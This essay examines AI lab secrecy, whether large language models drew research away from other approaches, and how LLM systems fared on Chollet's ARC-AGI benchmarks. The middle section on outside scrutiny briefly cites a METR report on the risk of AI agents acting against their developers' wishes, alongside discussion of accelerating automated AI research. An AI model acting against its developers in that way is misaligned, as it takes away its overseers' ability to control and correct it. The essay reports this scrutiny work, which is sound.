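OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. The company explained in general terms that reinforcement learning had taught the model to work through a long chain of thought before answering, and showed that accuracy rose with more of this training and with more time spent reasoning. But it did not publish the training method, and it hid the model's raw reasoning from users, partly to keep a competitive advantage.

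Outsiders spent the autumn guessing how o1 worked. Some thought it searched through a tree of possible steps, and others thought OpenAI had trained a second model to grade each step. On 20 January 2025, 130 days after the o1 preview, the Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched o1 on mathematics and coding tests. DeepSeek published the trained model and a paper on its method.

The method was simpler than many people had expected. DeepSeek started with an LLM it had already trained and gave it problems whose answers a computer could check. The model wrote a group of solutions to each problem. In simplified form, a solution earned a reward of 1 if its final answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The training procedure then compared each solution with the rest of its group:

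> advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose one solution out of four is right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the right solution has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the reasoning in the right solution more likely and the reasoning in the wrong ones less likely, and nobody has to mark the individual steps. DeepSeek trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, with reinforcement learning alone. Its score on a difficult American mathematics contest for school students rose from 15.6% to 71%.

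DeepSeek also reported that two approaches, tree search and grading individual steps, had not worked well for it. Other researchers could take that into account before spending months on either. Within days, a small group at the University of California, Berkeley, reproduced the basic effect with a small model and a number puzzle for about $30.

The 130 days are only a rough measure of the delay that secrecy caused. DeepSeek had published the formula above in February 2024, seven months before o1, and might have arrived at R1 without OpenAI's example. OpenAI also accused DeepSeek of training on the output of OpenAI's models. If it did, some of its speed came from copying. But OpenAI had been working on reasoning long before it released o1. In November 2023 Reuters reported on an OpenAI project called Q*, which could solve some school mathematics problems and which later reports linked to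 o1. Outsiders waited fourteen months after that report for a published method.

Even fourteen months is not much longer than OpenAI took to build the first GPT on the transformer, and Google had hidden very little about the transformer. By 2024 the field had far more people and money, so labs could catch up quickly without a paper to follow. The rush into LLMs that Chollet deplored probably offset some of the harm from secrecy, at least for LLM research. It would have helped much less with other approaches, where few people were trying to reproduce anything.

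The time outsiders spend catching up also doesn't necessarily delay AGI by the same amount. While other labs were working out how to build something like o1, OpenAI was developing o3, which it announced that December. Secrecy delays the field as a whole only to the extent that outsiders would have contributed had they known sooner. The Berkeley group's quick result suggests that they would have, but it was a small replication and doesn't show how much time earlier publication would have saved.

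DeepSeek's release also made OpenAI reconsider the secrecy that competition had helped to cause. Eleven days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Reddit users that the company was "on the wrong side of history" about openness, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is 'on the wrong side of history'* (2025). In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, meaning that anyone can download and run their trained parameters. OpenAI described the models' design but disclosed little about their training data.

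In late 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the best closed models by some months. Fortune (2026) reported in August that some of them were outshining Google's models. Researchers outside the leading labs can therefore study and modify systems that are close to the best publicly available, but they often cannot find out how the developers made them. Stanford CRFM gave the Chinese open-weight developers DeepSeek and Alibaba only 32 and 26 points, respectively, for transparency. The leading labs also have stronger unreleased models, so their actual lead is larger than the gap between public models.

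### Safety and outside scrutiny

Chollet regards slower progress towards AGI as a loss, but some people who favour secrecy want it slower, or at least want to keep dangerous abilities from spreading. Sutskever told Vincent that it would eventually be easy to do great harm with AI models, and that it made sense not to disclose how to build them. On this view, a delay caused by secrecy is partly a benefit, provided the labs keeping the secrets are careful.

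Critics of the GPT-4 report replied that secrecy makes models harder to check. Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI said people needed to know what data GPT-4 was trained on to judge where it would fail. He compared it to a self-driving car that had never been trained on snow. William Falcon, the head of Lightning AI, asked how outside researchers were supposed to suggest solutions. Sutskever agreed it would be good for more people to study the models, and said OpenAI gave some academic institutions access for that reason. Jess Whittlestone, who led AI policy at a British think tank, thought OpenAI had good reasons for withholding details but did not want companies to make such decisions alone. She wanted independent third parties to do more of the scrutiny.

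By 2026 some third parties were doing this, but secrecy limited what they could tell the public. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined internal data at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

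METR could share its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and describe in general terms what was missing, but readers still have to take much of its reasoning on trust. METR noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second opinion on it would be useful. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, pointed out that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which matters for judging whether the acceleration will continue. He still praised the company for allowing the investigation at all.

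Redactions on this scale can be avoided. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what was noted in the text. That report was about the risk of AI agents acting against their developers' wishes, so it may have contained less that a competitor could use.

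Public readers can also get a more confident account than insiders do. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described a large speed-up from AI in the company's research, but less than a doubling. The private version put the central estimate just below double and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR, which had read the private version, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) in November. It thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

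Anthropic evidently believes that publishing the redacted evidence would help other developers move faster. It therefore agrees with Chollet that secrecy slows them down, but gives this as a reason to keep the evidence secret. Pip White, the company's head for the UK and Ireland, wrote to a committee of the British Parliament on 4 December 2026 that the information was also "highly commercially sensitive". As with GPT-4, there were both safety and commercial reasons to withhold information, and outsiders cannot tell which were decisive.

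The committee had asked for the full report. White (2026) refused, though she accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify. Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, replied the same day that her reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety, and he asked for a confidential copy by 11 December (Byrne, 2026). Anthropic's concern about speeding up its competitors is a much weaker reason to refuse a confidential copy, because the committee could examine the evidence without giving it to them.

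## Did language models draw people and money away from other research?

LLMs took up a much larger share of AI research after OpenAI released ChatGPT, much as Chollet said. But the field grew so quickly that the number of papers on other subjects also rose. The evidence is stronger for Chollet's narrower complaint that researchers had little reason to work on a replacement for LLMs. Two prominent former OpenAI researchers have described something similar, and the largest investments in other approaches came only after he spoke.

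### Share and total

Chollet's remarks to Patel could mean two different things. He said that LLMs had "sucked the oxygen out of the room", which suggests that the total effort going into other research fell. But he went on to say that "all these new resources" were going to LLMs, which implies only that other research missed out on the growth, so its share of the total fell.

A share can fall while the total rises:

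> growth of other research = growth of the whole field × (new share ÷ old share)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI research starts with 100 units of money, 50 of which go to work outside LLMs. Total funding then grows tenfold, to 1,000 units, while the share going to other research drops from 50% to 10%. Other research now gets 100 units, twice as much as before, even though conferences would seem to be mostly about LLMs. With that drop in share, funding for other research falls only if total funding grows less than fivefold.

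A falling share of people and money can still harm other research when the total is rising. Students choose subjects partly based on where the jobs are, and chip designers build for the biggest customers. This is a different kind of harm from people abandoning a line of work, and it is harder to measure.

### Papers at the main conferences

The best counts come from *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026), which covers 80,814 papers accepted by five leading conferences between 2017 and 2025. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR cover machine learning in general, ACL covers language, and CVPR covers computer vision. Software extracted each paper's keywords, mainly from its title and its authors' own keyword list. Subtracting the papers with "language model" among their keywords gives a rough count of papers on other topics.

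| Year | All papers | "Language model" papers | All others | Share of others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 8,733 | Fewer than 340 | More than 8,393 | Over 96% |
| 2023 | 12,121 | 944 | 11,177 | 92% |
| 2025 | 19,800 | 3,720 | 16,080 | 81% |

The number of language-model papers grew about elevenfold in three years. All other papers fell from over 96% of the total to 81%, but their number rose by between 84% and 92%. Chollet's statement that "everyone is just doing LLMs" was therefore still an exaggeration a year after he made it.

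The keywords probably miss some LLM research, since a paper on AI agents may use an LLM throughout without naming it in the title. But other research would have shrunk since 2022 only if more than 11,000 of the 2025 papers were about LLMs, three times as many as Khanbayov and Kurban found.

The timing fits Chollet's account of OpenAI's role. GPT-3 came out in 2020, but the number of language-model papers stayed below 340 a year through 2022 and rose sharply only in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. Language models were the largest new research trend, but researchers also crowded into diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. Papers on diffusion models rose from about 128 in 2022 to 2,101 in 2025.

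Language research looks like an exception. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (2025), a survey of 77 computer science conferences, found that LLM papers made up more than 60% of the total at ACL and similar conferences by 2024. ACL accepted 2,755 papers that year, so at most about 1,100 were on other topics. In 2022 it accepted 1,651, of which fewer than 340 had a language-model keyword, so at least 1,300 were on other topics. The comparison is rough because the two studies classify papers differently, but it suggests that in this community the number of papers on other topics fell along with their share.

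Khanbayov and Kurban found the same pattern in ACL's older specialities, where work on correcting grammar or identifying the intended sense of an ambiguous word levelled off or declined in absolute numbers. But LLMs had learned to do most of these tasks, and a researcher who stopped building a separate grammar corrector in 2023 was not abandoning a rival route to AGI.

The overall count has the same problem. Most of the 16,080 other papers have nothing to do with AGI, so their growth doesn't show that rival routes to AGI grew. A few of the smaller topics are closer to what Chollet had in mind. Papers on world models, which learn to predict how an environment will respond to an action, rose from 4 in 2023 to 40 in 2025. Papers on state space models, a possible replacement for the transformer, rose from 3 to 42 over the same period. Together, the two topics still accounted for less than half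 a percent of the papers in 2025.

A fairer comparison is between the 2025 figures and what would have happened without the boom, but the result depends on the growth rate assumed. From 2017 to 2022 the five conferences grew by about 29% a year. Had that continued for three more years with LLMs remaining marginal, the conferences would have accepted about 18,000 papers on other subjects in 2025, roughly 2,000 more than they did. On that assumption, LLMs displaced about a tenth of the other research. But growth had slowed to 11% in 2022. At that rate the conferences would have accepted fewer than 12,000 papers of all kinds in 2025, and the boom would seem to have brought other subjects thousands of extra papers. Khanbayov and Kurban do not establish what caused the growth.

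### Concentration before ChatGPT

AI research had stopped becoming more varied well before the LLM boom. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, downloaded 1.84 million preprints in all sciences, dated up to August 2020, and picked out those on AI. An algorithm then sorted the vocabulary of the abstracts into several hundred topics. The researchers measured diversity in three ways, one of which works like this:

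> diversity = sum over all pairs of topics of (share of topic A × share of topic B × distance between A and B)

Two topics are far apart if they rarely occur in the same paper. A field divided equally between two unrelated topics, with a distance of 1, scores 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25. If one of them grows to 90% of the field, the score drops to 0.9 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.09. The invented example above would produce this same drop, even though its smaller topic doubled in size. Klinger and colleagues acknowledged that some of their measures may underestimate the range of ideas that a growing community explores, because those measures are relative.

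On this measure, diversity rose strongly after 2012, when deep learning began to succeed, and stayed flat from 2017. The result was much the same with a different topic-sorting algorithm and with equal numbers of papers sampled from each year. The plateau began before the release of GPT-3 and five years before the release of ChatGPT, so neither can have caused it.

Klinger and colleagues suspected large technology companies of narrowing AI research. In random samples of 1,000 papers, those with at least one author from a company were less diverse on every measure. Companies did more work on deep learning and the hardware for it, and less on older symbolic methods, health and ethics. The evidence was weaker when the researchers compared 188 individual organisations and adjusted for how much each one published, with companies clearly narrower in only 5 of 18 versions of the analysis. Some leading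 universities, including MIT and Stanford, were among the narrowest organisations.

Papers involving companies also received about twice as many citations on average, 26 against 14, so the companies' choice of subjects may have influenced other researchers'. Klinger and colleagues described this as speculation that needed testing. Little of any such influence can have been OpenAI's, because the companies that published the most in those years were Google, Microsoft, IBM, DeepMind and Facebook.

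A more recent study, *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026), covers the years after ChatGPT. It measured how much scientific papers differ in wording and technical terms. The measure, called Jensen-Shannon distance, is 0 for two papers that use the same terms in the same proportions and 1 for two that share no terms. In physics and mathematics, the average distance between papers hardly changed after 2022. The study describes computer science as coalescing around deep learning and generative AI.

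That fits Chollet's claim, but such measures can easily mislead. In the same study, health and life sciences papers also appeared to become much more alike after 2022, largely because many of them contain the same standard phrases. Most of the decline in diversity disappeared when the researchers removed the 105 most common phrases. Even if computer science did narrow after 2022, that would not show that LLMs caused it, because AI research had already stopped diversifying in 2017.

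### How a dominant approach holds others back

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that a research idea often wins because it suits the available hardware and software, whatever its other merits. In her account, a popular approach can hold back its rivals this way even if nobody cuts their funding.

Her main example is deep learning. Researchers had worked out most of its components by the end of the 1980s, but the ordinary processors of the time were inefficient at the many simple multiplications it required. The dominant programming languages in AI, LISP and Prolog, suited the rival approach of writing down knowledge as logical rules. Neural networks became practical only when researchers began using graphics processors (GPUs) developed for video games. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that could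 recognise cats. A year later another team did the same with two ordinary processor cores and four GPUs.

Hardware companies then began designing chips for deep learning. A new chip cost $30 million to $80 million and took two or three years to develop, so manufacturers concentrated on methods that already had customers. Hooker cites the capsule network, a design meant to correct some weaknesses in how neural networks process images, as a method that suffered as a result. It runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on the specialised chips that most AI researchers use.

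Chollet's preferred approach, program search, may also be poorly suited to GPUs, because it tries many different sequences of instructions and GPUs are best at doing the same simple thing many times over. If so, money spent on better chips for LLMs helped him less than it helped his competitors. Chollet can also cite Hooker's history as a precedent, since by her account a promising approach went unrecognized for about three decades while most of the field worked on something else.

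But this history doesn't show that OpenAI was to blame. Hooker wrote in 2020, before the LLM boom, about chips that companies had already designed around deep learning. She also wrote that it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on other hardware. And the GPUs that revived neural networks existed only because people had spent a great deal of money on video games, so heavy spending on one thing can help another.

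Chollet himself told Patel that researchers take up a benchmark once somebody has made initial progress on it, because others then try to beat the first team. He said this never happened with ARC because it was too hard for existing methods. On this account, most researchers would have ignored ARC even if OpenAI had never built ChatGPT.

### "A thousand times fewer people"

Chollet said that in 2015 and 2016 a thousand times fewer people were working on AI and progress was faster. The thousandfold figure is far too large if he meant researchers. The five conferences in Khanbayov and Kurban's study accepted 2,445 papers in 2017 and 14,399 in 2024, about six times as many. NeurIPS alone accepted 403 papers in 2015 and 4,035 in 2024, a tenfold increase.

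Attendance grew less, from about 3,800 people at NeurIPS in 2015 to about 16,000 in 2023. These figures somewhat understate the field's growth, because the conference has limited space and has sometimes sold out, but a thousandfold increase would mean nearly four million people. Chollet may have been including everyone who now builds products with AI, which would raise the ratio. But those people were not exploring new research directions, so they have no bearing on his point.

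His claim about the rate of progress is harder to test, because it depends on what counts as progress. AI systems have gained skills much faster since 2023 than they did in 2015 and 2016, but Chollet doesn't consider skill to be progress toward AGI. He said that in the earlier period someone could try an unusual idea and get interesting results. That was probably true, since the field was young and many simple ideas were still untested. But fewer such ideas would have remained as the field matured, even without LLMs.

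There is some evidence that large fields make poor use of new ideas. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects, including AI. They expected that in crowded fields, overloaded readers would judge each new paper by its relation to famous work, which would discourage authors from straying far from it. They also expected new ideas to compete so intensely that none could gradually build a following.

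The citations matched these predictions. In a field that published 1,000 papers a year, the ranking of the 50 most-cited papers changed a lot from year to year, with a correlation of 0.25. At 100,000 papers a year, the correlation was 0.74, so the same papers stayed at the top. Chu and Evans also scored papers for disruption, which is high when later researchers cite a paper without citing the work it built on. The last column of the table multiplies their percentages by the size of the field.

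| Papers per year in the field | Share that are highly disruptive | Implied number |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 0.6% | 600 |

A field that grows a hundredfold gets about seven times as many highly disruptive papers, so their share falls steeply but their number still rises. That is a very small gain for the extra effort, but it doesn't support Chollet's statement that progress was faster when the field was smaller. Chu and Evans could reply that the additional disruptive papers do little good if nobody notices them.

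They found that a field's size mattered even after they allowed for the passage of time, although they could not rule out other causes. Their data predate ChatGPT, and they studied the size of fields rather than the dominance of one method within a field. If they are right, AI research would have had this problem however it grew. OpenAI attracted many people to the field, but so did others, and Chollet's own Keras library must have brought some people in.

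### What Sutskever and Tworek said

Two researchers who helped create the boom have complained about it in terms similar to Chollet's. One is Ilya Sutskever, who defended the secrecy around GPT-4 when he was OpenAI's chief scientist. He left in 2024 and co-founded the laboratory Safe Superintelligence (SSI). In November 2025 he told Patel that "scaling sucked out all the air in the room" and that everyone then started to do the same thing. As a result, he said, there were "more companies than ideas by quite a bit".

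Sutskever called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He thought companies liked scaling because it was a safe investment. Researchers paid to come up with something new may fail, but a company that adds data and computing power to a known recipe can be fairly sure of getting a better model. This explains the rush into scaling even without hype, since investors would have found the recipe attractive whichever company had discovered it.

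He called the training recipe behind LLMs a big breakthrough, and did not say that scaling had delayed AGI. He said the field was now returning to research "just with big computers". In his view, the boom had left researchers with the computing power that was lacking in the 1990s, when people had good ideas but could not show that they worked.

New ideas do not necessarily need the largest computers. Sutskever pointed out that AlexNet, the network that started the deep learning boom in 2012, ran on two GPUs, and that no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. He guessed that 64 GPUs from 2017 were about as powerful as two of today's. By that measure, a small group can now afford experiments that only a wealthy lab could run in 2017. Patel objected that the transformer became the standard design only after people had tested it at increasing scales, and Sutskever agreed.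 So a small group may be able to invent an alternative to LLMs, but without a lot more computing power it will have trouble persuading others to switch.

Jerry Tworek, who led the team behind OpenAI's reasoning models, left in January 2026 after nearly seven years at the company. He told colleagues he wanted to explore "types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years*. In an interview that month, which The Decoder reported, he said the industry had committed to the transformer six years earlier and had been scaling it up since. He thought this worked but was not the only way forward. He also blamed pay, which he called "pretty crazy these days", saying that researchers who earn that much do not want to risk their jobs, so they choose projects that will show results soon.

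Both men know how a leading lab chooses its projects, and both had spent years working on the approach they criticised. They also had a commercial interest in criticising it, since Sutskever was running a lab that promised to do something different and Tworek founded one soon after he left. Neither offered figures for how many people or how much computing power had moved away from other approaches. Their accounts are good evidence about the mood inside OpenAI but weaker evidence about the field as a whole.

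### Money for other approaches

Investors have put several billion dollars into labs that say they are looking beyond the standard approach to LLMs. Sutskever told Patel that SSI had raised $3 billion. AMI Labs, which the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun founded after leaving Meta to work on world models, raised about $1 billion in March 2026. Tworek's new company, Core Automation, raised $100 million at a valuation of $1 billion, according to Sacra's *Core Automation*, and by May 2026 was in early talks to raise another $300 million to $500 million. Chollet's lab, Ndea, has not disclosed how much it has raised.

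The disclosed investments come to about $4.1 billion. Nearly three-quarters of that went to SSI, and Sutskever has said so little publicly about its methods that outsiders can't tell how far they depart from LLMs. Without SSI, the total is about $1.1 billion, which is still a lot by the standards of the period Chollet was nostalgic for. OpenAI's backers made headlines when they pledged $1 billion at its founding in 2015, and AMI Labs raised about that much in a single round.

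SSI accounts for a small share of the industry's spending. Patel cited public estimates that OpenAI alone was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments, not counting the cost of running its models for customers. Sutskever replied that OpenAI must divide its computing power among many projects, so the amount available for any one idea is closer to SSI's than the totals suggest. He may be right, but the leading labs don't publish how they divide their computing power or staff between LLMs and other research, so outsiders can't calculate how much of either goes to each, as a share or in total.

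Much of the money for the new investment probably came from the LLM boom. Nvidia, which has profited enormously from selling GPUs to LLM developers, reportedly invested in Core Automation. Investors were also backing the founders, and Sutskever and Tworek owe much of their reputation to the models they built at OpenAI. Neither could probably have raised such sums for a lab without a product if ChatGPT had not convinced investors that AI research could be profitable.

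Core Automation also depends on the boom for its tools. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation* reports that the company wants to find learning methods and architectures that improve on the transformer, using small teams of people who direct AI agents. Today's agents run on LLMs, so if the plan works, LLMs will have helped to develop their replacement.

An advance in LLMs helped lead to the ARC prize, the best-known effort to get researchers to look beyond LLMs. Knoop, Chollet's main collaborator, told Patel that he had known about ARC since the pandemic but had set it aside because he was busy running Zapier. In January 2022 he read a paper showing that LLMs solve more problems when they write out their reasoning step by step. It surprised him so much that he gave up his executive role to work on AI, which eventually led him back to ARC and to funding the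 prize.

However, more money does not buy proportionally more research if prices also rise. If funding for alternatives doubles while the cost of hiring a good researcher triples, that funding pays for only two-thirds as many researchers as before. High pay at the leading labs has certainly made hiring harder for everyone else, probably most of all for universities, which cannot match it. No available figures show whether this outweighed the extra funding, but it is the most plausible way the boom could have reduced the total amount of work on alternatives.

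The new money also came after the period Chollet was describing. Between GPT-3's release in 2020 and the middle of 2024, investors rarely put this much money into rivals to LLMs. Sutskever announced SSI eight days after Patel released the interview with Chollet, and the other three labs followed in 2025 and 2026.

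## How language models have done on Chollet's own tests

LLM-based systems have now almost solved all three versions of ARC-AGI, the newest within six months of its release. The successful systems reason at length, write and test programs, or keep careful notes on what they have learned. The LLMs of June 2024 did little of this unless developers built software around them to do it. Chollet was wrong to expect that such abilities would be very hard to add to an LLM, but his view that an LLM needs more than a large memory has held up better.

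### ARC-AGI-1

In the first public contest on Chollet's puzzles, in 2020, the best entries searched through combinations of hand-written operations. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) reports that scores then rose only gradually for several years. Much of this slow period came before ChatGPT, so the rush into LLMs can't explain all of it. Program search was making little progress without good intuition to guide it.

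LLMs began to do well on the puzzles when people used them to write programs. Six days after the podcast, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, published a score of 50% with GPT-4o. He had the model write thousands of short Python programs for each puzzle and kept those that reproduced the example pairs. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) lists his score among the early LLM-based results. GPT-4o scored 5% when ARC Prize asked it for answers directly. Greenblatt used a public and somewhat easier set of puzzles, but that can account for only part of the difference.

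Contest entries, which had to run offline on limited hardware, improved more slowly. ARC Prize announced a record of 39% on 21 June 2024 and one above 40% on 19 July. By the end of the 2024 contest, which drew 1,430 teams, the best open entry had reached 53.5% on the private puzzles. It used test-time training, Jack Cole's method of training a model further on each puzzle's examples.

OpenAI, the company Chollet blamed for the setback, then built the first system to pass 85%, the score he had given for average people. On 20 December 2024 he announced that a preview of its o3 model had scored 75.7% within the public leaderboard's $10,000 spending limit, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. His statement, reposted by the programmer Simon Willison (2024), said o3 showed "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models" and that "all intuition about AI capabilities"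 would need updating.

ARC Prize estimated that the cheaper run cost about $20 a puzzle, when it could pay a person about $5 to solve one. The other run used 172 times as much computing power, so it would have cost about $3,400 a puzzle. In 2025 ARC Prize raised its estimates roughly tenfold, because it had decided that the price of o1-pro, a very expensive OpenAI model, was a better guide. That put the larger run at roughly $30,000 a puzzle.

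OpenAI had also trained o3 on the public training puzzles, as Chollet said in the announcement. Developers are supposed to use those puzzles to teach a system the format. ARC Prize tested o3 on different puzzles, so the model could not have copied the answers. But the training makes it harder to tell how much of the improvement came from a general ability to adapt and how much from practice at this kind of puzzle.

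The cost soon stopped being much of an objection, and scores kept rising. By November 2026 the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

### ARC-AGI-2

ARC Prize released a harder version in March 2025, three months after the o3 announcement. It keeps the coloured grids, but each puzzle usually combines two or more hidden rules, and the designers removed puzzles that a computer could solve by trying every possibility. ARC Prize also tested people and found that they could solve all the puzzles without training. The median attempt took 2.3 minutes.

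When ARC-AGI-2 launched, LLMs that answered without reasoning scored 0% on it, and reasoning models scored only a few percent. A preview of o3 that had scored about 76% on ARC-AGI-1 scored roughly 4% on ARC-AGI-2. A person who is good at the first set of puzzles doesn't do drastically worse on the second, so this drop supports Chollet's suspicion that a high score on ARC-AGI-1 did not show a general ability to handle new problems.

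The 2025 contest ran from March to November, and the top score was 24.03%. The winners, Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget of the chipmaker NVIDIA, used a small language model with 4 billion parameters and spent about $0.20 a puzzle. They trained it on synthetic puzzles and then on the examples given in the test puzzles. The rules allowed this training, but it was close to what Chollet had called cheating when he told Patel what would persuade him. The winning score is therefore a better measure of what contestants could do at low cost than of how well a model handles surprise.

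Teams that could pay for larger models scored higher by having them check and revise their own work. ARC Prize (2025) called these methods "refinement loops", in which the system proposes a solution, tests it on the examples, and uses the errors to write a better one. In December 2025 the start-up Poetiq used this approach to score 54%, at about $31 a puzzle, with a Google model that had scored 31% on its own.

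A refinement loop can use plain English instead of computer code. Jeremy Berman had set a record of 53.6% on ARC-AGI-1 by having an LLM evolve Python programs. He later switched to English instructions and, using xAI's Grok 4, scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2. Another system, which built up Python programs with help from the same model, scored 77.1% and 26.0%, at an estimated $2.56 per ARC-AGI-1 puzzle. English instructions are much less exact than the programs Chollet had in mind, but they worked at least as well here.

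By mid-2026, leading models had overtaken these purpose-built systems. ARC Prize lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 89.2% in June, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 92.5% in July, and GPT-6.2 Astra at 95.8% in November.

Contestants caught up with most of this on far weaker hardware. The 2026 contest gave each entry four modest GPUs, twelve hours and no internet connection, so entrants could not send the puzzles to a frontier lab's model. The results came out on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that four teams had passed 85% on the private puzzles. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won with 91.25%, almost four times the previous year's winning score. *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (EconoTimes, 2026) described his award as the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize.

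### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released on 25 March 2026, replaces the still grids with small video games. At each step the player receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and a set of permitted actions. Nobody explains what the objects are, what the actions do or how to win. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the likely goal, and plan how to reach it.

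The score compares the number of actions an agent takes on each level with a baseline from people playing the game for the first time, then combines the results across games. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that 100% means finishing every level of every game at least as efficiently as the human baseline. An agent that eventually wins every game by trying actions at random would still get a low score.

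Counting actions brings the test closer to Chollet's definition of intelligence than the earlier, static puzzles did. Each action gives the player more experience, so a player who needs fewer actions has learned from less experience. His formula divides by experience, so wasting actions lowers the result. The static puzzles could not measure this because every solver received the same few examples.

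A score of 100% is also harder to reach than it sounds. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimated from the official gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. People can solve all the games, but most people take more actions than the baseline.

The best model at launch scored 0.51%. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays to find out why the scores were so low. The models often noticed correctly what an action did on the screen but drew the wrong conclusions about how the game worked. They also abandoned correct ideas or stuck with wrong ones.

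GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.78% in July on games that ARC Prize had not published, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% on them two weeks later. By then, OpenAI had begun to suspect that the test was limiting its model's performance.

### What a model remembers between moves

OpenAI's complaint was about the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and carries out the model's moves. An LLM has no memory of its own between requests, so it can use only as much of the game so far as the harness sends it.

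The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see a list of its moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began dropping the oldest messages.

OpenAI ran the model again with two settings from its own products. Retained reasoning keeps the model's thinking from one move to the next. Compaction replaces a long conversation with a summary, whereas the official harness would have cut off the beginning. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

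The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%. The scores aren't comparable because OpenAI used the public games, while Opus 5's score came from the unpublished ones. Sol had scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the unpublished ones with the same official harness, so the public set was easier for it.

Chollet largely accepted OpenAI's argument. In a statement added to The Decoder's article, he said general-purpose settings were fair if the company offered them to all its customers and had not developed them for ARC-AGI-3. He considered harnesses unfair if they were made for the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format. He conceded that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", but thought this acceptable if ARC Prize reported the settings and the cost.

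ARC Prize therefore tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, in two ways. Its Standard harness carries forward whatever notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning state, in a form outsiders can't read, and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September 2026, gives these scores for the unpublished games, with total costs rounded here to the nearest $100:

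| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |

On the Standard harness, Astra scored lower and cost more to run when it reasoned less, because it took more actions to finish a game. With the Provider Adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly mattered. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to none. That run presumably had little private reasoning to preserve, so much of the adapter's benefit may have come from keeping a better record of the game.

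OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, used the higher figure and called the benchmark saturated. Many reports then compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two models had used different harnesses. TNW, which had made the same comparison in its launch coverage, said the fair comparison was 62.7% against 7.8%. That is still an eightfold improvement in two months.

The case for the Standard harness is that it treats every company's model the same way, tests whether a model can decide for itself what is worth remembering, and leaves notes that outsiders can inspect. OpenAI argues that no score measures a model in isolation, and that because it trained its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, a score obtained without that reasoning is a poor measure of how the product behaves.

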